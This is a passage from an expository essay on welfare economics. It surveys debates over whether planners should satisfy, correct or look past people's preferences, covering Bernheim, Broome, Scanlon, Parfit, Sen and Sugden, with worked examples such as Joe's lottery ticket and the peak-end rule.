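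Even if a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, one that SuperReasoner invented arbitrarily would not be a preference that Joe had all along. This argument applies to choices in which people have to weigh different goods against each other, which are the choices planners most need help with. It does not apply to the energy tariffs, since anyone who did the sums correctly would find the cheapest one.

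Hausman endorses purification even though he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. He replies that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it and regrets them afterwards. These facts are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without assuming a hidden reasoner inside her. Fumagalli similarly argues that the conditions of information and consistency apply to the preferences themselves, whatever psychological process produced them.

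A more precise version of this reply uses structural rationality, which concerns only how well a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. The woman in Hausman's example intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. She could become consistent with a single change, by giving up either the cake or the goal of staying healthy. A defender can say that her other plans depend on her health, so abandoning that goal would create new conflicts. If that fails, he can add that health is generally good for people, but then he is using a belief about what is good for her to choose between the two changes.

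Thoma poses a dilemma for anyone who bases welfare on latent preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against her own better judgement, which is implausible for people who give the usual answers to Allais's problem. If they are hypothetical, it is unclear why satisfying them would serve the actual person's interests.

Thoma's solution is to base welfare on people's more fundamental desires for features of their options, such as taste, healthiness and low cost. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose, and they sometimes do it badly. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth who turns down a mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat has made a mistake by her own standards. The pie would have satisfied desires she already has, even though no inner agent already preferred it.

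A person's desires may not determine a complete ranking of her options. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. Someone who wants all three qualities may have no precise view of how much each matters. An economist who assigns her a complete ranking treats her desires as more precise than they are, and may "correct" a choice that was acceptable by her own standards. Thoma therefore rejects attempts to reconstruct complete preferences and defends a more cautious method that Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel.

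### Trusting choices only where they agree

In Bernheim's method, an economist first decides which choices deserve deference, then ranks outcomes using only those choices, even if they conflict with each other.

The first step risks circularity. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim instead calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstands her options in a way that conflicts with information she has, and would choose a different available option if she understood them. Norma's choice of the yellow box was a mistake because her indirect judgement rested on a false memory and she would take the red box if she looked inside again. If she had preferred pears to apples, her choice would not have been a mistake, even with the same false memory.

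Regret alone does not prove that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may just have changed her mind. But if she says she thought the box contained bananas, she has identified the error. Bernheim applies the same reasoning to an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. A bystander who pulls him back can point out that he was looking the wrong way and that he waits for traffic when he sees it.

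Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used this test to study financial decisions. One asset is a $10 investment that earns 6 per cent a day, compounded for 15 days. Another pays $24 after 15 days. The two are equivalent, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. Suppose a man would pay up to $18 for the plainly described asset but only $14 for the other, and he fails a test on compound interest. Economists then have evidence that he misunderstood the complicated description, and can use his $18 valuation for both. If he turns down the compound-interest asset at $15, he loses $3 by his own standard. They found that teaching people about compound interest improved their knowledge but did not reduce such losses overall.

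Bernheim holds other economists to the same burden of proof. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when posted prices include sales tax than when the store adds it at the register. They based their welfare analysis on the choices people make when the tax is visible. But their survey of shoppers leaving the store showed that people knew about the tax. Bernheim objects that the different presentation may have changed what shoppers paid attention to without causing any misunderstanding, so neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

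The second step deals with conflicts between choices that remain after the proven mistakes are removed. For example, Norma might value a mug at anything from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is worded, even though she understands her options each time. Under Bernheim's rule, x is better for a person than y if and only if, among the choices that merit deference, she never chooses y when x is available.

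| Price | If she values the mug at $3 | If she values the mug at $5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Buys it | Buys it | Better off buying |
| $4 | Keeps her money | Buys it | None |
| $6 | Keeps her money | Keeps her money | Better off not buying |

At $4, she sometimes buys the mug and sometimes keeps her money, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. This lack of ranking is different from indifference. If she valued the mug at exactly $4, a 50-cent discount would make buying the better choice, but at $3.50 the rule still ranks neither option higher. More evidence can narrow the range of valuations. If she gave the $3 valuation because she thought the mug was cracked, an economist can discard it. If every remaining valuation is $5, she is better off buying at $4.

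Bernheim proves that this is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Coherence: the ranking never runs in a circle.
- Respect for unambiguous choice: if a person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- Consistency with the first step: no choice that passed the first step counts as one she could have improved on.

In the proof, the condition about unambiguous choice includes every ranking that the rule yields. The condition about the first step excludes all others, because a ranking that put x above y, when she had chosen y with x available, would imply that a choice that passed the first step was mistaken. This first-step condition is also the easiest to question. Some bad choices may pass the first step only because nobody can prove what went wrong, and a planner who suspects this has little reason to assume they can't be improved.

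Infante and colleagues regard the method as a close relative of purification, because it produces rankings only where choices don't vary with the context. Thoma replies that the method needs no inner agent. If someone picks the same option however it is presented, that is good evidence that the option serves her desires better. If her choices vary with the presentation, her desires may be too vague to settle the matter, or economists may not know enough. This is convincing unless the same error affects every choice. For example, drivers may overestimate the time they save on a toll road however the operator words the sign.

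Bernheim concedes that the rule may settle few cases when choices are very inconsistent. But a planner can sometimes decide without resolving every conflict between choices. In a study of default contribution rates for American workplace pensions, he and two colleagues found that their conclusions about welfare depended surprisingly little on which choices they trusted. Employees who opted out of the default mostly behaved as if doing so was little trouble, so counting that trouble in full or only in part barely changed the results.

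### Why a better-informed preference should have authority

Even if a planner could find out what residents would prefer with better information, she would still need a reason to satisfy those preferences instead of the ones they have. The philosopher David Enoch's "Why Idealize?", an article that Sobel sets out to answer, argues that subjectivists about well-being, who think that a person's desires make things good for her, cannot supply one. Enoch compares desires to a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, improving someone's desires makes sense if they are a guide to what is good for her independently of them. But if her desires are what make things good for her, improving them looks like a device for getting more plausible answers.

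Sobel replies that a subjectivist can care about accuracy, because people can be right or wrong about what their options are like. In a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, the organisers make sure that he is equally hungry for each flavour, that he cleans his palate between tastes, and that his toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They want to give him an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't need an opinion about which one he should like. A desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. For example, if a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart because she has a false picture of him, she wants a life with the man she imagines.

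Sobel's argument is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only some of the corrections that economists want to make. The hungry workers may have misjudged how much they would want a Mars bar a week later, and the argument applies to them to the extent that they did. The students who valued the mugs, however, knew what a coffee mug was. The argument doesn't justify changing someone's attitude to losses, or making her answers to Allais's problem consistent, when she accurately understands what she is choosing.

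Other philosophers have doubted whether a fully informed self is possible. Sobel raised this problem in 1994. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each would be like to live, but some experiences rule out others. Someone who has sampled many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. Fumagalli quotes related objections from Don Loeb, who argued that the informed self would be so different from the actual person that its motives would have no clear bearing on her good, and Connie Rosati, who argued that the actual person might not accept the informed self's judgements as authoritative. In 2025, the economist Mario Rizzo called the link between satisfying hypothetical preferences and the actual person's welfare tenuous.

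Fumagalli answers that these objections apply to ideal preferences and not to informed ones. They are indeed much weaker against informed preferences. A patient who learns the risks of an operation is still recognisably herself, and her doctor can often tell her the risks and ask what she wants instead of speculating. A planner deciding on a bridge cannot do this with people who have not yet moved to the county.

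### How much judgement the corrector has to supply

Fumagalli also defends informed preferences against the objection that nobody can reconstruct them. Economists have plenty of evidence besides people's choices. They can track people's eyes to see which options they noticed, and ask factual questions to check that they understood the problem. In experiments, people who learn that their choices are intransitive are often willing to revise them. When someone's valuation varies, economists can at least put upper and lower limits on it. Fumagalli concedes that reconstruction typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare, but thinks any account of welfare would too, because the concept is itself partly evaluative.

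He also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. This argument is harder to accept. If the payoffs measure how well people achieve their own goals, it is plausible that being informed helps, because someone who knows which tariff is cheapest is more likely to save money. But if they measure welfare in some other way, that measure, rather than a person's informed preferences, determines what is good for her.

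Some corrections require more judgement than others. To correct a choice of energy tariff, a planner has to do little more than calculate what each tariff would cost and assume that people prefer to pay less. To correct a choice of snack, she has to decide whether the time of ordering is irrelevant or part of what the person cares about. Bernheim admits that every welfare analysis has to make this distinction. He suggests assuming that people do not care about the circumstances of a choice for their own sake, partly because the analysis would otherwise be of little use to a planner who chooses for them.

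Corrections for lack of self-control are harder to justify. Many people plan to save next year and then spend the money when the time comes. Economists often treat the plan as the true preference and attribute the spending to "present bias". Bernheim objects that people may equally well be thinking too abstractly when they plan, and discover what matters to them only when the moment arrives. Few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent more time at the office. He wonders whether economists who favour the long view are successful people who work too much and think everyone else should be more like them.

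A complete theory of how people choose might not resolve such disagreements. Suppose a shopper gives every product two scores. She rules out products that fall below a threshold on the first score, then buys the remaining product with the highest second score. One economist may conclude that she buys the most eye-catching product that is good enough. Another may conclude that she buys the best product that is eye-catching enough for her to notice. Both predict the same purchases, but they disagree about which score measures her welfare.

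Even when a mistake is obvious, correcting it may amount to paternalism. Thoma acknowledges that her approach permits what she calls means paternalism, in which a government leaves people's goals alone but overrules their choice of how to pursue them. She doubts that everyone who wants economists to defer to people can accept this. If officials should respect a man's judgement even when he is wrong about what is good for him, it is unclear why they may overrule him when he is wrong about which pension would serve his goals.

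## The case that preferences answer to what is good

A resident who wants the park can usually say why. Her children would have somewhere to play, and she could walk there after work. She is unlikely to give her own wish for a park as a reason. Some philosophers take this to suggest that people generally prefer things because they judge them to be good. These philosophers also hold that people can judge wrongly even when they have the facts right. On this view, the planner should listen to residents mainly to learn what they have noticed about the park, and their wanting it does not by itself make it worth building.

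In *The Status of Well-Being*, T. M. Scanlon (1996) argues that the fact that a person desires something hardly ever gives her a reason to pursue it. Her reasons come from whatever makes the thing desirable. For example, if Scanlon fully appreciated how speaking French well would change his life, he would probably want very much to learn it, and learning it would probably be good for him. But it would be good because of the conversations and books it made possible, and his desire would be a response to them. If so, theories of informed preference may correctly identify what is good for people, since well-informed people tend to want it, but wrongly explain why it is good.

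People also have desires about things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Scanlon imagines someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. Her life is no better if it does, unless she is an astronomer who has spent her career on a theory the star would confirm. More information does not always remove such desires. Someone may admire a woman he has never met and hope her struggle succeeds. Learning more about her may strengthen that hope, but her success does not make his life go better.

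A defender of desire theories can reply that some desires matter even if satisfying them never affects what a person experiences. Most people don't want anyone to interfere with their bodies while they are unconscious, and would think such interference bad for them even if they never found out. That seems right, but the defender still has to explain why this desire counts and the one about the star does not. The obvious explanation is that a person's body is part of her life and the star isn't, which is a judgement about lives rather than desires.

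### Broome's argument from self-confirming beliefs

The philosopher John Broome, in *Why economics needs ethical theory*, attacks the preference-satisfaction theory by looking at how people decide about complicated things. Someone choosing a career or a car has to balance advantages against disadvantages, and she ends up preferring one option because she concludes that it would be better for her. His argument goes roughly like this:

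1. Suppose that if you prefer A to B, your preference makes A better for you than B.
2. Suppose also that you prefer A because you believe that A is better for you.
3. Then your belief produces your preference, and your preference makes your belief true.
4. So your belief about what is better for you guarantees its own truth.
5. That is not credible. Some beliefs do guarantee their own truth, such as the belief that you have a belief, but a belief about which career would be better for you does not.
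6. So preferences that rest on such beliefs do not determine what is better for you.
7. If a preference about a complex matter does not rest on such beliefs in the proper way, it is irrational, and an irrational preference does not determine what is better for you either.
8. So the preference-satisfaction theory fails, at least for complex matters.

Broome's main example is the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Suppose a stronger guard rail on a bridge would cut each driver's chance of dying there by one in 10,000, and each driver would pay $500 for it. Among 10,000 drivers, the rail would save one life on average, and together they would pay $5 million for it. Cost-benefit analysts use figures like this as the value of saving a life.

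To arrive at $500 rationally, a driver would have to consider how long he is likely to live, how good those years will be and who depends on him, and decide whether years in the distant future matter less than the next few. Suppose he decides that they do, and offers only $300. The preference-satisfaction theory implies that the rail is then worth $300 to him and that he can't have been wrong to discount his later years. Broome suspects that most people find the problem too difficult and form their preferences in some less commendable way. Preferences formed that way have no better claim to determine what the rail is worth.

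Believing something will do you good sometimes helps to make it so. A patient may feel better because she trusts her treatment. But if her trust has no effect, she was wrong, whereas the driver in Broome's argument can't be wrong. Giving the driver better information doesn't solve the problem. Even if he knows his exact life expectancy, he still has to decide how much his later years matter, and on an informed-preference theory whatever he concludes will be true.

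The argument does not apply to simple tastes. Norma prefers apples to pears because she likes them more, without having concluded that they are better for her. Step 2 is therefore false of her, yet her preference is not irrational. Broome can accept this, since he draws his conclusion only about complex matters.

A preference theorist might try to extend this exception by counting only preferences that do not rest on beliefs about one's own good. Suppose a woman is choosing between law and teaching, and she wants interesting work, a good income and time with her children, each for its own sake. On the restricted theory, these basic preferences determine which career is better for her. If she concludes that teaching would be better, she is judging what those preferences imply. She can be wrong about that, so believing it no longer makes it true. Thoma's proposal to base welfare on people's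 more fundamental desires has a similar structure.

This is probably the best reply to Broome, but it leaves the planner with much less to go on. The planner can observe that the woman became a teacher, or ask which career she prefers, but on the restricted theory neither her choice nor her stated preference determines which is better for her. The theory also needs a way to weigh income against time with children. If the woman simply wants one more than the other, that settles the weighting. But if she gives more weight to time with her children because she thinks it matters more in a good life, the weighting again depends on a belief about her own good, and Broome can repeat his objection.

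Step 7 is also open to doubt. The woman might learn the facts about hours and pay, imagine a day in each career and find herself drawn to teaching. Her preference would then rest on factual beliefs but not on a belief about what is better for her, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Scanlon's lecture also gives a reason to doubt step 2. He argues that the concept of well-being has surprisingly little role in a rational person's thinking about her own life. The woman cares about her children and her work, and she doesn't need the further thought that they raise her well-being. If he is right, fewer preferences rest on beliefs of the kind Broome describes. But this does little to help the preference theorist, because Scanlon also thinks that the woman is responding to reasons that her preferences did not create.

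### Parfit's agony argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought he had a decisive argument against subjectivism about reasons, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what she wants. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out its two premises: people have reasons now to avoid future agony, and subjectivists cannot account for this. For example, a young man might be able to take a pill today that would prevent agony when he is seventy, but even after careful and informed thought, he doesn't care what happens to him then. Parfit would say he still has a strong reason to take the pill, though nothing he now wants gives him one.

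Critics have long objected that subjectivists can't explain why a thoroughly selfish person has reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that he may not have one, but it is much harder to accept that someone may have no reason to avoid his own agony.

An obvious reply is that agony already involves a desire, since people in agony want it to stop. Parfit agrees that a sensation is agony only if the person intensely dislikes it, and that people have no reasons for liking some sensations and disliking others. But he denies that liking and disliking are kinds of desire. He argues that people can have desires about the future but cannot dislike a pain they are not yet having, and that desires, unlike dislikes, can be fulfilled or unfulfilled. He also distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to have a sensation one dislikes. That want would be fulfilled if the person still had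 the sensation but stopped disliking it.

Sobel answers that these differences show only that likings are unlike some desires. Likings could still be a special sort of desire, about how a present sensation feels. He also asks what it could mean to like one sensation more than another, if not to prefer having it for the way it feels. The philosopher Roger Crisp offered a counterexample, a person who has never known serious pain and briefly wants it for its novelty without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants the novelty and not the feeling. He adds that people have unusually accurate information about the sensations they are having, so a subjectivist should be most willing to count desires about those sensations.

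Sobel makes a good case about present pain, but the young man is not yet in pain, and Parfit put more weight on this point about time. Sobel thinks Parfit defines subjectivism so narrowly that even a successful argument would refute fewer theories than one might expect. For instance, a subjectivist could count a person's future desires as well as his present ones, and at seventy the young man will want the agony to stop.

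If later desires count, subjectivists must also decide what to do when they conflict with earlier ones. Scanlon notes that it would be easy to explain why the later desire should take priority if the pleasure of getting what one wants were what mattered. It is harder to explain if all that matters is that the world is as the person wants it to be. However subjectivists resolve such conflicts, a planner who bases pensions or health policy on what young people now choose may leave out most of the desires the policy will affect.

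### Strong preferences and strong claims

A person can also want something very much without having much claim to other people's help in getting it. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It does not follow that he has as strong a claim to help with the monument as to help with getting enough to eat. Yet a planner who went only by the strength of the man's preferences would have to put the monument first.

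Scanlon calls a standard for comparing benefits and burdens subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it does not. He argues that subjective standards conflict sharply with most people's intuitions about which claims are urgent. The philosopher Thomas Nagel later argued similarly that if he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have very little reason to care whether he gets to the top.

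Subjective standards also let people with unusual preferences demand more of everyone else. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall notes Scanlon's worry that such standards leave others open to being "held up" by people who have expensive tastes or attach great importance to minor things. Scanlon considered the reply that people have some control over their tastes and should pay for the expensive ones themselves, but he thought that how a person came by a taste seems irrelevant to the strength of his claim.

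The monument example does not show that the man is wrong about his own good. His life might go best if he went hungry and finished it. Darwall argues that Scanlon's real subject was what people can legitimately demand of one another, even though he wrote in terms of well-being. Scanlon later said that explaining well-being and explaining which interests matter morally were less closely related than he had first supposed. Read this way, the example counts against using the strength of preferences to divide public money, whatever well-being turns out to be, but not against the man spending his own money on the monument. A county might owe him enough to live on without owing him a monument, even if he would use the money to build one.

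Scanlon was not satisfied with his own case for objective standards. He thought people do use them, but the reasons for doing so seemed to him inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to say that food is urgent because people can claim it from others, and that they can claim it because it is urgent.

### Objective lists and capabilities

A planner who accepts these arguments needs a different goal. She might adopt an objective list, a set of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Friendship, knowledge, achievement and enjoyment are common entries. Scanlon prefers the name "substantive good" theories, and includes any theory with a standard for how well a life is going that doesn't depend entirely on the person's desires. This definition also covers the view that only pleasant experience matters.

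Scanlon rejects that short list using the example of a man who is happy only because he does not know that the people he takes for devoted friends are deceiving him. Scanlon believes this man's life is worse for him than an equally happy life with real friends. A longer list can include real friendship as a separate good. A desire theory can also explain the case if the man wants real friends, but it gives no reason to object to a life of deception for someone who doesn't mind being deceived.

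The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed measuring people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy and taking part in social life. One reason to measure capabilities instead of income is that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. The same tax rebate may give a resident who walks easily all the mobility she needs, while a neighbour who uses a wheelchair still can't board the bus. Relying on preferences can also mislead, because people who have long had few options may have learned to want little. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further than Sen by listing ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment.

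These measures would change what the planner asks about her three projects. She would ask who could use the bridge to reach a hospital or a job that they can't reach now, rather than add up what residents would pay for it. For the park, she would ask whether children in the county have anywhere safe to play, not how much residents like parks. A rebate might help residents who can't afford heating and make little difference to the rest.

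Scanlon warns against treating a measure of this kind as a full account of well-being. Two people may have the same capabilities, or the same share of what John Rawls called primary goods (income and wealth, powers and liberties, and the social bases of self-respect), even though one is much happier and more successful than the other. Sen and Rawls meant to measure only the parts of a life that social institutions are responsible for, so their standards are better suited to setting a county budget than to helping a doctor advise a patient on how to spend her last year.

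### Paternalism and disagreement over the list

Critics of objective standards fear that an official will impose her idea of a good life on people who don't share it. Defenders can reply that knowing what is good for a person does not by itself give others the right to impose it on him. A doctor may be certain that a patient would be better off without cigarettes and still have no right to take them away. Capability theorists also aim at what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat, so a government concerned with capabilities has no reason to make him eat.

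This is a good answer about how people use their opportunities, but it is weaker when officials decide which opportunities to provide. If the planner pays for a clinic because health is on her list, residents who would have preferred a theatre lose the money for it, even though nobody has asked them to use the clinic.

Broome instead argues that economists rarely make decisions in their role as economists, so they cannot impose their ethical opinions on anyone. He thinks they should offer their opinions and argue for them, because people need advice when forming preferences about complicated matters. People already consult doctors and financial advisers because they assume these experts are better judges of what is good for them. This answer suits an economist who advises on a bridge better than the planner who decides whether to build it.

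People also disagree about what should be on the list. Nussbaum responds by keeping her list general, so that people with different religions and philosophies can accept it for political purposes and each society can work out the details. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and left the selection and the weights to public discussion. Broome points out that some opinions have better arguments behind them than others, in ethics as in physics or geography. He says an economist whose ethical views rest on bad arguments should find better ones and not "hide behind the preferences of other people". This assumes that ethical arguments can be better or worse. A moral subjectivist would have to explain that in her own way, but disagreement alone does not refute it.

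Weighing the items on a list of what is good is harder than choosing them. Hardly anyone would leave out health or friendship, but a planner choosing between a clinic and a park has to know how much of one is worth how much of the other. If she decides this by asking residents, their preferences regain much of their influence.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner objected that objective theories can't capture how well-being is relative to the person who has it. A man may have friends, knowledge and achievements and find all of them hollow, and it sounds odd to tell him that his life is going well for him. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, argues that Sumner did not fully show that subjective theories have a decisive advantage. An objective theory can also account for the hollow life by requiring that a person endorse or enjoy a good before it counts. Hersch's compromise standard, which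 includes endorsement, does this. However, the more such conditions an objective theory adds, the less it differs from a subjective theory in practice.

### Preferences as evidence of well-being

A planner who denies that preferences make things good for people can still pay close attention to them as evidence of what is good, just as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever. Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend welfare economics on this basis in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, but hold that the preferences of self-interested people who judge their interests reasonably well are reliable evidence of their welfare. Fumagalli contrasts this view with his own, on which satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare.

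The evidential view avoids Broome's objection. If the woman prefers teaching because she believes it would be better for her, the planner learns of that belief from her preference, and the belief can be false. Broome finds it very plausible that preferences are a good indicator of well-being in many contexts. He doubts this for the value of life, where people have to combine the good of many different years and ethical theory may improve on their first thoughts.

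On this view, preferences also have less authority than most economists give them. Hausman concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare, though the liberal arguments for letting people choose for themselves may still apply.

Hausman and McPherson claim that their defence does not depend on any philosophical theory of well-being. This seems doubtful, because an economist can't tell whether someone is a good judge of her own good without knowing something about what is good for her. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough. Everyone knows that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it, and economists can know this without knowing which things are good in themselves or why.

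In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, on which people's choices are worth studying even if platitudes can show economists what is good for people. Economists can use platitudes to check how well people choose in obvious cases, then trust their choices in similar cases that are less obvious. For example, platitudes can't settle whether cotton or polyester school uniforms would be better for children, but a parent who reliably buys shoes that fit can probably judge shirts fairly well too.

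Even on this reading, Hersch's objection about conflicting measures still applies, because other measures can pass the same kind of test. As a further example of such a conflict, he cites a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, who compared the pain that patients reported during the procedure with their judgements of it afterwards. Those later judgements had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03). They had a much stronger correlation (0.67) with the average of two numbers, the worst pain and the mean pain over the last three minutes. Researchers call this pattern the peak-end rule. An invented example shows how far it can depart from the total amount of pain:

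| | Short procedure | Long procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain level | 7 for ten minutes | 7 for ten minutes, then 2 for five minutes |
| Total pain | 70 | 80 |
| Worst pain | 7 | 7 |
| Mean pain in last three minutes | 7 | 2 |
| Peak-end average | 7 | 4.5 |

The long procedure contains everything in the short one plus five more minutes of mild pain, but patients who follow the peak-end rule will prefer to repeat the long one. A hospital that goes by their preferences will choose the long procedure, and one that adds up their pain from moment to moment will choose the short one. The platitude that pain is bad for people is not enough to settle which hospital is right. Hausman could reply that the patients misremember how much pain they had, so they lack the true beliefs that his view requires. That is a good reply if seeing the numbers would change their minds. But if a patient studies the table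 and still wants the gentler ending, her preference still conflicts with minimizing her total pain, and only a view about what matters in her life can settle which to follow.

Alexander Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of well-being, or in some other sense the best evidence available. Considering only self-interested people does not show this, because someone can pursue her own interests and be mistaken about what they are. If economists add that she must be a good judge of her interests, they then have to show that she is one. A doctor can check a thermometer against another instrument she already trusts, but the natural way to check preferences is against a theory of well-being, which Hausman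 and McPherson hoped to do without.

Economists might instead look for cases in which the main theories agree. A household that knowingly picks the cheapest of several identical energy tariffs has more money for whatever is good for it, whether that is pleasure, the satisfaction of its desires or the things on an objective list. Economists can check choices like this without deciding between the theories, and can gain some confidence in the people who make them. But that confidence may not extend to those people's other preferences. A driver who says a guard rail is worth $500 to him has probably never bought anything like it, and will never find out whether he was right.

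## The case for protecting choice and public debate instead

Whether planners satisfy residents' preferences, correct them first or work from a list of what is good, they are deciding what to maximise on other people's behalf. Some writers think planners should not make this decision. The British economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, argues that economists should look for arrangements that each person could accept from his or her own point of view, and leave people free to choose within them. Other writers put more weight on public debate, in which people can change their minds about what they want before anyone counts their preferences.

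### Advising citizens instead of a planner

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden develops a contractarian approach, which treats people as parties to possible agreements with one another. On this approach, there is no overall judgement of what is best for society, only the separate judgements of the people in it, so the economist advises citizens rather than an imagined benevolent planner.

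In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this role to a financial adviser's. A thirty-year-old choosing a pension plan can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. She doesn't have to decide yet whether to spend it on a world cruise, her own care or rehoming stray dogs, and it isn't her adviser's job to say which would be best. Citizens can similarly judge economic policies by how wide a range of options each would give them.

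Under the opportunity criterion, more opportunity is better for a person than less, whatever she turns out to prefer. One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something else she might conceivably want. Suppose a private firm opens a toll bridge at no cost to the public and the old road stays free. Drivers then have more opportunity, even if some never cross the bridge.

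People can value opportunity without having settled preferences. Sugden describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and noticing chilled cans of sweet drink. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, so he isn't sure whether to buy one. He does, but he wouldn't have if the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is unstable, but even on reflection he is glad that he could act on it. He believes many people feel the same way, and that economists have this in mind when they praise consumer sovereignty.

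### A lottery ticket bought on Monday and sold on Tuesday

Sugden tests the idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 on Monday and sell it back for £9 on Tuesday. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe's attitude to risk depends on his mood, which varies at random. When he is unhappy he would rather have the ticket than £11, and when he is happy he would rather have £9 than the ticket. He happens to be unhappy on Monday and happy on Tuesday, so he buys the ticket and then sells it. He ends up £2 poorer with no ticket, which in either mood he would consider worse than never having bought it.

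A government could leave Joe free to do this, forbid him to resell the ticket, or forbid the shop to sell it to him in the first place. To compare these policies, Sugden gives never buying a utility of 0 and buying then selling a utility of −1. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 by the unhappy Joe's preferences and −2 by the happy Joe's. If Joe is unhappy on Monday and has an even chance of being happy on Tuesday, the expected utilities are:

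| | By the unhappy Joe's preferences | By the happy Joe's preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to buy and resell | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| No resale | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| No purchase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Freedom doesn't come first in any column, and weighting the two moods unequally doesn't change that. If the unhappy Joe's preferences get a weight of *a* and the happy Joe's get 1 − *a*, freedom scores 2*a* − 1.5, a ban on resale scores 4*a* − 2 and a ban on purchase scores 0. Freedom beats the ban on resale only if *a* is below 0.25, and beats the ban on purchase only if *a* is above 0.75. Since *a* can't be both, a planner who measures Joe's satisfaction this way will always find a reason to restrict him.

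The opportunity criterion gives the opposite result because it applies to each choice at the time Joe makes it. On Tuesday he might want to keep the ticket or take the £9, so a ban on resale would remove an option he might want. A ban on buying the ticket on Monday would do the same. Joe can admit that he sold the ticket for less than he paid and still say that he did what he wanted on both days and is glad nobody stopped him.

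This result depends on looking at the two choices separately. Joe never wants to buy the ticket and then sell it at a loss, and someone who cares about how the two days turn out together can reasonably prefer one of the bans. The example shows that a person can value this kind of freedom without contradicting himself, and Sugden claims little more than that. Thoma thinks Sugden's criticisms of preference purification give economists no reason to go so far, since a cautious form of welfare economics survives them.

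Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, doubts that most people see themselves as Joe does. Many people who know their preferences are unstable do not value the chance to act on all of them. He quotes Malte Dold and Christian Schubert's criticism that Sugden's ideal agent resembles "a faceless being that stumbles through life". Sugden's earlier reply to Schubert, *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, describes the ideal more mildly. Someone who accepts her future preferences as her own is only leaving future decisions to her future self, who may think hard about them and may have cultivated better tastes by then.

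### Options that harm or overwhelm

More options can also leave people worse off. Fumagalli mentions the effort of choosing, the risk of addiction, and situations where each person gains from doing something that hurts everyone if they all do it. For example, two fishermen who must keep to an agreed catch may both do better than two who are free to exceed it.

The best-known evidence that choice can overwhelm people is an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which a supermarket tasting booth offered either six jams or twenty-four. Shoppers who tasted from the larger range were less likely to buy. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated the result, and asks how Wal-Mart and Amazon could have done so well by offering enormous ranges. He relies on *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), which combined 50 experiments and found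 an average effect of virtually zero, though the results varied considerably. However, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for the conditions under which people chose. More options do not usually overwhelm people, but they can, so an official drawing up a list of pension funds should check whether its length is likely to do so.

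Self-restraint is a harder problem for Sugden. A smoker may want shops to refuse to sell her cigarettes, but in his formal analysis the opportunity to restrict one's own future options has no value. She can't rely on the market either, because if one firm sells her a way to restrict herself, another will sell her a way out. Sugden accepts that some people want limits that others enforce, especially on addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending to allow for this. But he calls these cases "exceptional", and wonders why critics focus on them so much when most inconsistent choices have nothing to do with self-control. Fumagalli answers that people restrain themselves in this way all the time. More people want protection from cigarettes than from jam, so how common these cases are probably depends on the product.

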